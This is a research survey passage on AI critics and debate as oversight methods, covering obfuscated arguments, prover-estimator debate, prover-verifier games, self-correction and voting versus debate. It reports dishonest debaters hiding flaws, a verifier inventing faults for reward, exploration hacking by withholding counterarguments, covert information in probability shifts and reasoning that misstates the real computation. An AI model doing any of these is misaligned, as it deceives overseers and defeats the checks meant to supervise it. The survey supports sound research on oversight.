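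On grade-school word problems, the three DeepSeek models in the study reached the right answer after incorrect working 55% to 78% of the time, but wrote out a correction less than 6% of the time. A critic could therefore find a real error in the working and be wrong to reject the answer. Qwen3-4B, the fourth model, corrected the working more often, in 42.7% of cases, and corrected only the final answer in 20.1%.

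The effect also appeared on new problems that Phan and colleagues wrote for the study, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. It persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not just solving the problem again. But silent correction almost disappeared when nobody planted an error. The working and the answer were then usually both right or both wrong, and at most 1.9% of cases combined incorrect working with a correct answer. A critic that judged these models' answers from their working would therefore seldom be wrong about errors the models made on their own.

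For some purposes, the written reasoning does not need to match the model's actual computation. A proof, for example, is valid or invalid however the model arrived at it. A mismatch matters more when a critic reads the reasoning to learn why an agent chose an action, because the stated reasons could all be sound while the real ones go unexamined.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The false proof about 2,047 had only 14 divisions to check. A much longer argument can contain a flaw that neither its author nor the critic can find. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this in *Debate update* with RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The critic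 knows that at least one of these two statements is false but cannot tell which without information about the factors. The debater can keep dividing the range into smaller parts, and almost every part that the judge examines will contain no factor.

The obfuscated-arguments problem arises when a long argument contains a flaw that nobody can locate. It threatens judged debate, which assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The judge cannot solve it by siding with any critic who insists that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which nobody has identified a mistake. Random checks help only if the argument is short or contains many flaws. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 10 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

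A judge could learn that factors are hard to find and that a critic's failure to name one proves little, so Barnes and Christiano do not expect the factoring example itself to mislead judges. Their concern came from experiments in which people debated physics questions. For every question they were studying, Barnes and Christiano found it possible to build a dishonest argument that looked like an honest one.

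To build a dishonest argument of this kind, the debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right but has only about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. The honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps, so length alone did not expose the dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to remain correct unless they contain many flaws.

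### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid the problem is to make the debater write out the entire argument in steps a person can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) showed that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument may be far too long to produce, even if the model's own computation is short.

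Brown-Cohen and Irving's newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, keeps most of the argument unwritten and changes the critic's job. The critic becomes an estimator, which has to judge how likely the parts of an argument are to be true but does not have to find the flaw. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states how likely it is to be right.
2. The prover breaks the argument for the answer into a few smaller claims.
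3. The estimator assigns probabilities to those claims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. The prover chooses one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge the last claim directly.

The prover gains if it correctly says whether an estimate is too high or too low, and gains more if the error is larger. It loses if it names the wrong direction. The protocol compares each estimate with the estimator's probabilities in the next round, and the last estimate with the person's judgement.

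Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false answer into ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which (the numbers are invented). The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while also stating that one must be false, so the answer has no chance of being right. To win, the prover has to show where the estimator is wrong, but whichever claim it picks is probably true, and the estimate for that claim is then off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten parts again, the next round's estimates are off by about one point. Hiding the flaw this way gains the prover almost nothing.

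Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. First, an honest prover can earn a positive reward against any estimator if it knows the answers to all the smaller claims and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. Second, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward without using vastly more computation than the prover, even if the argument is unstable.

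The number ρ (rho) measures how stable an argument is. If each part of the argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that at least half do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to bring the share down to half, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof with 14 essential steps has a ρ of 14, because one wrong step can invalidate it.

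The protocol can require a great deal of computation when every step of an argument matters. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels into which the debate divides the argument. Suppose a proof has 1,024 essential steps and the prover repeatedly divides it in half. Each division has a ρ of 2, and ten divisions reach a single step, so the guaranteed reward is 1/2^11, or 1/2,048. The estimator must keep its errors below that reward, and the computation in the theorem grows with the square of the precision required, here by a factor of more than four million. Checking all 1,024 steps would take less computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore claim to save computation only for very stable arguments, such as those that rest on many pieces of evidence.

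The protocol can also reject a true answer if every argument the prover can find for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false alarms because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from equally unstable false ones. In a July 2026 revision, they corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

Replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) announcement of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The stability condition supports her caution, since the honest arguments in her own experiments with Christiano could also fail because of a single mistake. *How to Avoid Debate* uses a single prover instead, so there is no need to assume that two models are equally capable or that one of them is truthful.

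The first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate did not work. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy in the main experiment stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each of them a probability of about 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, but acknowledge that their models were small and their debates shallow. They did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment does not show whether the protocol can prevent obfuscation in practice.

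## The case that a critic changes what the answering agent aims at

A critic can change what an agent aims for from the start, as well as find faults in its finished answers. If an agent's answers have to survive criticism, an answer that merely looks right is less useful to the agent, so it may aim for a different kind of answer.

Let J(a) be the probability that a judge accepts answer *a* after reading it alone. A generator selected for the judge's approval will tend to produce the answers with the highest J(a), including convincing wrong ones. With a critic, the judge also reads *c*, the strongest objection the critic can find, and the generator's score becomes J(a, c). If the critic gains whatever the generator loses, the generator does best with the answer whose J(a, c) is highest after the critic has lowered it as far as possible. A persuasive answer therefore loses value if the critic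 can find an objection that leads the judge to reject it.

In an invented example, a judge working alone accepts 80% of sound answers and 90% of polished but flawed ones, so the answering agent does better by aiming for polish than for soundness. A critic then exposes the flaw in 70% of the flawed answers. The judge accepts 10% of those and still accepts 90% of the rest, so acceptance of flawed answers falls to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90%, or 34%. The answering agent now does better by aiming for soundness if the judge still accepts more than 34% of sound answers after hearing the critic's objections to them.

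| | Sound answers accepted | Flawed answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 80% | 90% |
| Critic whose objections seldom mislead the judge | 70% | 34% |
| Critic whose spurious objections often mislead the judge | 30% | 34% |

The more often spurious objections lead the judge to reject sound answers, the more real flaws the critic has to expose for the answering agent to do better by giving sound answers. If the judge still accepts 70% of sound answers, the critic has to expose more than a quarter of the flaws. If the judge accepts only 30%, the critic has to expose more than three-quarters.

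The generator must also be able to find a sound answer. Suppose it finds one only 40% of the time, and otherwise has to admit failure and gets nothing. Aiming for soundness then wins approval 28% of the time (0.4 × 70%), while bluffing wins it 34% of the time. For questions that are too hard to answer, Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent for admitting ignorance, but only if it can defend the admission against its opponent. Otherwise agents could plead ignorance about everything.

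### Judged debate as a game

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, each agent chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. One of their examples is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Alice can't now switch to Hawaii, because changing her answer counts as defeat. If Bob can always name a better destination when one exists, Alice can win only by starting with the best one. She therefore has to choose her first answer with Bob's reply in mind, so a system trained this way can answer without holding the debate.

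Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, suggests how many more questions a judge could settle with the help of such a game. A judge working alone can settle only questions that are quick to answer. If one agent supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose evidence is quick to check, such as whether a large Sudoku has a solution. Irving and colleagues showed that if two agents play perfectly over enough rounds, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take an extremely long time.

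One such problem is counting the primes below a very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether one number is prime.

The proof puts no limit on the agents' computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. Obfuscated arguments arise when Bob can't tell. Irving and colleagues also assumed that the judge can follow the argument and won't simply side with prior beliefs. The agents must be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Training also has to settle on honest play. It might instead cycle, with both agents learning to be honest and forgetting how to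 expose lies, until one starts lying again and wins for a while.

Irving and colleagues tested the debate game with handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that received only a few pixels. Two search algorithms with access to the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one to support the correct digit and the other to support a wrong digit chosen in advance. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The dishonest player could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, which gave the honest player an advantage it would not have in an exchange of unsupported claims.

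Researchers have since tried to keep honesty the best strategy for agents with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if the answering agent gets almost all questions right whenever neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Brown-Cohen's doubly-efficient debate achieves this kind of guarantee for a restricted set of problems, and prover-estimator debate achieves it for a wider set. But in prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on what the dishonest prover is doing, which makes that strategy harder to learn.

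*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed that dependence. In the earlier example of a drug that two-thirds of studies favour, a false conclusion means that at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a false claim by checking one of them at random. If Alice says only that 50 of 99 studies favour the drug, a single false claim could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this sensitive to error.

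Each study may need a separate debate. If claims split into 99 at each of three levels, and Bob has a one-in-four chance at each level, he catches a lie at least one time in 64. About 300 repetitions therefore give a 99% chance of catching it, even though there are 970,299 claims at the lowest level. Li and colleagues proved that a correct Alice can win whatever Bob does, provided she has an argument that is not too sensitive, and that Bob can almost always defeat an incorrect Alice whatever she does. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problem if it only looks up human judgements and assumes nothing about how people reach them.

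### Prover-verifier games and the cost of legibility

In judged debate, a critic helps the judge with each answer. A prover-verifier game instead makes the judge harder to fool by training it on answers written to deceive it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems.

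They first tested simpler rewards. A model rewarded only for correct final answers became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. When they instead rewarded a model only for convincing a small verifier, continued training could drive its accuracy below 20%, as the argument about J(a) predicts for a generator whose judge is easy to fool.

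The full game repeats three steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that do so.
3. A new verifier trains on solutions that include those from the latest prover.

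Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people could check its solutions faster and more reliably. The verifier usually had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than usual made training unstable, while one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they did not tune the training for every size.

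The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. They avoided the loss by separating solving from explaining, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work without changing the answer, in a form that a small verifier could check.

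The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original game. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their version of the original game did not let the prover reason privately before writing its solution, which could partly explain the low score.

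Separating the two tasks also removes the pressure that is supposed to improve the answer. Only the translator has to satisfy the verifier, so nothing pushes the solver toward answers that withstand checking. Clearer explanations can still help a verifier reject wrong answers. But the translator writes them after the solver has chosen its answer, so they may not reveal why the solver chose it.

### Training, selection and instruction

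Criticism can affect answers through training, the choice among finished drafts, or the instructions an agent receives when it answers. Only training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

In training, the verdict after criticism becomes a reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator the share of the judge's votes that favour it and the critic the rest. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rewards a proof with the score from a verifier that lists the proof's faults. At first, this verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults existed and justified the score. After they added its ratings to the verifier's reward, the average rating rose from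 0.85 to 0.96 and the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. Those ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so errors in its judgement could have inflated the improvement.

The generator also had to grade its own proofs. If the verifier found a fatal error in a proof, the generator received no reward for giving itself full marks, but could receive up to 0.24 out of 1 for reporting the error accurately. This gives an agent that can't solve a problem a reason to admit it.

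A system that selects among drafts can leave the generator unchanged. Suppose the generator writes 100 drafts, half of them sound and half flawed, and the judge accepts them at the rates in the table above. Without a critic, the judge accepts 40 sound drafts and 45 flawed ones, so 47% of the accepted drafts are sound. With a critic that seldom misleads the judge, it accepts 35 sound drafts and 17 flawed ones, and the sound share rises to 67%. With a critic whose spurious objections often persuade the judge, it accepts 15 sound drafts and 17 flawed ones, and the share is 47% again.

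Selection can't produce a sound answer if none of the drafts is sound, and generating more drafts raises the chance that a flawed one is accepted. If a generator writes 20 flawed drafts and each has an independent 34% chance of acceptance, at least one will almost certainly pass. On the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues' system starts with 64 proofs, reviews each one 64 separate times, and revises the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 reviews. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Training, selection and revision all contributed to these results, so we can't tell from them how much the model's aims had changed.

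Instruction is the weakest form of pressure. An agent may know from its prompt that a critic will review its work, but no training has rewarded it for preparing. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis with more than 50 agents in opposed roles. A planner states what an acceptable result must contain before any work begins, and the user approves the plan. Other agents write and run the code. Critics, which run on a different company's models, check the code, the charts and the final output against the plan. Any critic can veto the work and send it back, and the agents that produced it can't approve it.

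In 522 customer sessions, the critics passed the first attempt 130 times. Another 351 sessions succeeded after further attempts, and users rejected the results of the remaining 41. The 92.1% success rate therefore counts any result that a user did not reject. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, who work for the company that built the system, did not measure how often the critics rejected sound work, so they can't know how many of the 392 sessions with further attempts had an error in the first one. Later attempts used 38.6% of the computing credits in those sessions, or 63% as many as the first attempts.

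On one task, matching invoices to recorded expenses, the system was right in 18 of 20 trials and a single agent in 6 of 10. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. The result also doesn't show that the agents wrote better answers because they expected criticism. Three-quarters of first attempts failed review even though the plan had set out the criteria, so vetoes and repeated attempts probably account for most of any benefit. A test of expectation alone would compare first drafts from agents that knew about the review with first drafts from agents that didn't.

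### When surviving a challenge is evidence of truth

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues designed their system for coherence, meaning that agents with conflicting goals keep the result within limits they all accept. A result that survives a challenge is coherent in this sense but may still be false. For example, a report can pass every review and still be wrong if every agent wrongly assumes that a company's financial year ends in December. Users rejected 41 results, all of which the critics had approved. The causes included misunderstood requests and unusual financial years, which the critics lacked the information to recognise.

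Competition between agents is not enough to ensure that more coherent arguments are more likely to be true. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analysed debates in which two agents must defend opposite answers and can say anything without penalty. They argue that the messages in such a debate can always end up carrying no information about the right answer, for example if both agents argue with equal confidence whichever answer is true. This is a worst case, and they accept that competitive debate has helped judges in some experiments. But a guarantee requires something that makes false claims harder to defend than true ones. In their own protocol, agents supply quotations, which a program compares word for word with the source. The pixels in the digit experiment gave the judge a similar kind of evidence.

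In general, surviving a challenge is good evidence of truth only if the critic would probably have found a serious flaw and the judge would have recognised it. The judge must also be able to dismiss spurious objections, or true answers will fail as often as false ones. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett (2025) states the underlying assumption that the side in the right will generally have more and better arguments. This is plausible when evidence is plentiful and open to both sides, but less so when neither agent has the decisive fact or when the judge already believes the wrong answer.

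*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training to keep an AI research agent honest. Training must come close to the point where neither debater can do better by changing its strategy, and honest answers must be the best strategy there. The people whose judgements supply the reward must also be reliable on the questions they receive. A model could undermine the training by never trying certain strategies, such as raising a strong counterargument it is concealing from people, so that training never rewards them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. Even if training succeeds, they would continue it while the agent is in use and limit the agent to work where a few errors can't do serious harm.

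Even when the verdict is correct, an agent can choose which true arguments to make. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that it can use this choice for another purpose. In the vacation debate, an agent that rightly recommends Bali could choose arguments that also promote a particular hotel. They studied a form of debate in which the judge tolerates small errors in the probabilities an agent reports. An agent can shift many of these probabilities slightly and still win, while the pattern of shifts conveys information about a question nobody asked. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for shifts that persist across rounds limits this strategy but requires more work from the judge.

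## The case that the gains come from voting and extra computation

The arguments so far explain why criticism ought to help, but they don't show how much of the measured improvement it causes. If the sceptics are right that most of the improvement comes from generating extra answers and taking a vote, a user could skip the discussion and get nearly the same accuracy for less money.

### How much a vote can add

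Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time (these numbers are invented). It makes five independent attempts, and the most frequent answer wins, with ties broken at random.

| Times the right answer appears | Chance of this | Chance that it happens and the right answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Two | 34.6% | 26.4% |
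| One | 25.9% | 1.4% |
| None | 7.8% | 0% |

The vote is right 59.6% of the time, almost 20 points more often than a single attempt, even though no agent has read another's work. Two right answers out of five are often enough, because the three wrong ones rarely match. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about a model that is right only 30% of the time, and adds that the benefit of more samples diminishes after about 40 samples.

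Voting can also lower accuracy. If all the agent's mistakes led to the same wrong answer, the five-way vote would be right only 32% of the time. And if the agent always got the same 40% of questions right and the rest wrong, voting would not change its accuracy.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved a general version of this result in *Debate or Vote*. If independent agents are each more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one, the accuracy of their vote approaches 100% as their number grows. The formula understates the accuracy of small groups. In the example above, it guarantees nothing for fewer than 78 agents, so the direct calculation is a better guide to the systems people run.

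### Why discussion might add nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also proved a theorem about the discussion itself. They represent an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The chance that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, then draws its answer from that set. Averaged over both draws, the chance equals the share.)

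In each round, the agent reads its peers' previous responses, and usually its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for each response that gives that answer. This update follows from Bayes' rule if the agent treats the responses as random draws from the probabilities it is trying to learn.

Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It reads one response from a peer with the same odds. With probability 0.6 the peer is right, and the agent's belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong, and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief is

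0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6,

which is where the agent started.

The general proof is almost as short. Let *a* be the weight on the right answer, *S* the total weight and *p* = *a*/*S* the agent's belief. The agent reads *n* responses. The theorem requires a symmetry condition, that the average belief of the agents who wrote those responses also equals *p*. The expected number of right responses is then *np*, and the agent's expected new belief is

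(*a* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = (*pS* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A sequence like this is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler may win or lose a great deal, but cannot expect to come out ahead.

An individual debate can still end far from where it started. The update works like Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball, returns it and adds another of the same colour. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes each peer as contributing one unweighted ball. An urn that starts with three white balls and two black ones still ends up mostly black about 31% of the time, depending largely on the early draws. Agents that update this way can come to favour a wrong answer because a few early responses happened to give it.

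The symmetry condition holds when identical agents all read one another, as in Du and colleagues' original procedure, or when an agent rereads only its own answers. It can fail when agents differ or when some read more peers than others. But even with different agents, the group's combined share of weight on the right answer stays constant in expectation if they all read one another and have the same total weight. In that case, variety may improve the first vote, but discussion still adds nothing on average.

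The theorem applies to the average agent, not to the final vote, and discussion can make the vote slightly less accurate. Suppose five agents all start with weights of 3 and 2, which give each a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. A vote on their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round in which everyone reads all five answers, the average belief is still 0.6, but a new vote is right only 66.7% of the time. This happens because the agents now share a belief that is higher in some debates and lower in others, and a fall in belief reduces the vote's accuracy more than an equal rise increases it. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 26 percentage points, while a fall to 0.4 removes 37.

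*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason why debates often peak early. Over the rounds, the agents read increasingly similar text and their answers grow more alike, so a vote adds less.

### Debate and voting on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared a plain vote with debate, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or five of Llama 3.1-8B, both small open models. The plain vote used the agents' first answers. In the debates below, the agents then went through two rounds of reading all their peers' responses and revising their own before they voted. Each debate therefore used 15 responses, while the plain vote used five.

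| Accuracy (%) | Qwen: one agent | Qwen: vote | Qwen: debate | Llama: one agent | Llama: vote | Llama: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
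| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the better reply) | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

Longer debates did not close the gap. With five rounds of revision, the average fell to 70.5% for Qwen and 67.6% for Llama. Choi and colleagues also tried debates in which each agent read only some of its peers' responses, or a central agent merged them. None of these variants had a higher average than the plain vote.

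The averages make voting look better than most of the individual results do. With Qwen, debate averaged below voting only because of the two mathematical tests. On the other five, debate matched voting or beat it by up to 2.7 points, which could be chance on sets of 126 to 300 questions. The HH-RLHF scores are weak evidence about either method, because each question has two options and every score was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Voting's advantage was more consistent with Llama. The table is good evidence that these debates added little to a vote, but weaker evidence that they were worse than voting outside mathematics.

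Larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate came within about a point of voting on all four benchmarks tested. None of these is a reasoning model.

To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the individual agents, before any vote, over five rounds. In most cases it barely changed. Qwen's average went from 79.0% to 78.7% on HellaSwag and from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy on formal logic was an exception, falling from 49.4% to 40.5%.

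The lines also leave out what may be the largest change. They begin at round 1, apparently after the agents had first read one another's answers. Qwen's average on arithmetic at that point was 54.0%, compared with 81.4% for a single Qwen agent that had not read any other agent's answers. If the first exchange caused that drop, the drop is far larger than a theory of no expected change allows.

In a second, more direct test on formal logic, the researchers ran the next round five times from the same point and compared the average accuracy with the agents' current accuracy. The two never differed by more than 2.3 points in six comparisons. This fits a martingale, but a debate would also fit if agents weighed one another's reasons and were misled about as often as they were helped.

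Some earlier reports may have found that debate beats voting because of how a program extracted the answers. When Choi and colleagues scored GSM8K with the extraction rule that Du and colleagues had used, debate got 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, debate got 88.7% and voting 94.0%. The older rule had marked many correct answers as wrong, which lowered the score for voting more than the score for debate.

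### The earlier case against self-correction

Two years earlier, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had questioned whether a model could improve its reasoning without outside feedback. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. After two rounds, every model they tested was less accurate on every benchmark. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 fell only from 75.9% to 74.7% on the full set, but one round of review cut its score on CommonsenseQA from 75.8% to 38.1%.

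Telling a model to find problems implies that there are some, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. But GPT-4-Turbo also lost accuracy when the prompt said that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was right.

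They traced earlier reports of success to three flaws in the comparisons:

- **The experimenters used the answer key.** Some studies stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Even random guessing would raise the score, since only wrong answers get another try.
- **The first prompt left out part of the task.** In one writing exercise, the model had to use 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback made clear that it had to use all of them. Once Huang and colleagues put this in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.
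- **Debate used more responses than the vote.** Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment of Du and colleagues on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems instead of 100. Three GPT-3.5 agents that debated for two rounds wrote nine responses and scored 83.0%. A vote over three responses scored 82.5%, and a vote over nine scored 88.2%.

The sceptics' clearest comparison comes from the debate result. Adding six responses to an initial three raised the score by half a point when the agents used them for discussion, and by 5.7 points when they used them for fresh attempts. Huang and colleagues therefore regarded debate as another way to find the most consistent answer, with the model doing the voting instead of a program that counts answers.

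Reasoning models now check their work as they go, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that they gain little from an added review. These built-in checks may not help much either. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that after a reasoning model reaches a candidate answer, further reflection mostly confirms it, and usually less than 2% of these reflections correct a wrong answer.

But the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is now too sweeping. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and found that, pooled across models, self-correction raised scores on every benchmark. It helped most on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, where Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0%. The study did not compare the second attempt with a vote over the same number of answers, so extra computation could still explain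 some of the gain. Results for open models remain mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) found that always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

### Counting answers without judging reasons

The martingale theorem assumes that a response affects its reader only through the final answer. Suppose four agents say that 2,047 is prime, and a fifth says that it is not prime, because 23 × 89 = 2,047. An agent that follows the theory adds four to the weight on "prime" and one to the weight on "not prime", but an agent that does the multiplication can disregard the other four.

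Choi and colleagues' proof therefore does not apply to agents that can tell good reasons from bad ones. Liu and colleagues add a term for the agent's own critique of what it has read, and show that expected belief in the right answer rises if the critique favours that answer more strongly than the agent already did. Without that term, the agent's belief is a martingale again. Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions, as Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. One of those assumptions is that at least one agent starts with a response that clearly fits the truth best.

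Which assumptions fit may depend on the language model. Zhao and colleagues found that discussion among copies of the older Qwen2.5-3B did little better than a vote, much as the martingale theorem predicts. Copies of the newer Qwen3-4B, however, continued to outperform the vote from round to round.

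## How independent the agents' errors are

Cross-checking and voting both need agents that fail on different questions. If every agent fails on the same question, none of them has the right answer, and if they also give the same wrong answer, their agreement makes that answer look reliable.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, the average was 60%, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

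Two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different developers, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. Two strong models from different companies can therefore agree on wrong answers more often than two weak models from the same company. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. When a question is mislabelled, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same mistake, and accurate models would do this most often.

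In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether polling models can filter out shared misconceptions. They asked five open models 25 times each about common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and future events. None of the five ways of combining the answers was consistently more accurate than a single answer. Making the sampling more random hardly helped, because it changed a model's most common answer only 2.9% of the time.

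The polling questions all had two possible answers, so all the wrong answers to a question matched. This removes one of voting's main advantages, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard two-answer questions as the easiest case for polling. In the earlier example, the agent was right only 40% of the time, but the vote succeeded because the wrong answers were scattered. The experiment shows that a poll cannot correct a misconception that most of the answers share, but it does not show that voting fails on problems with many possible answers.

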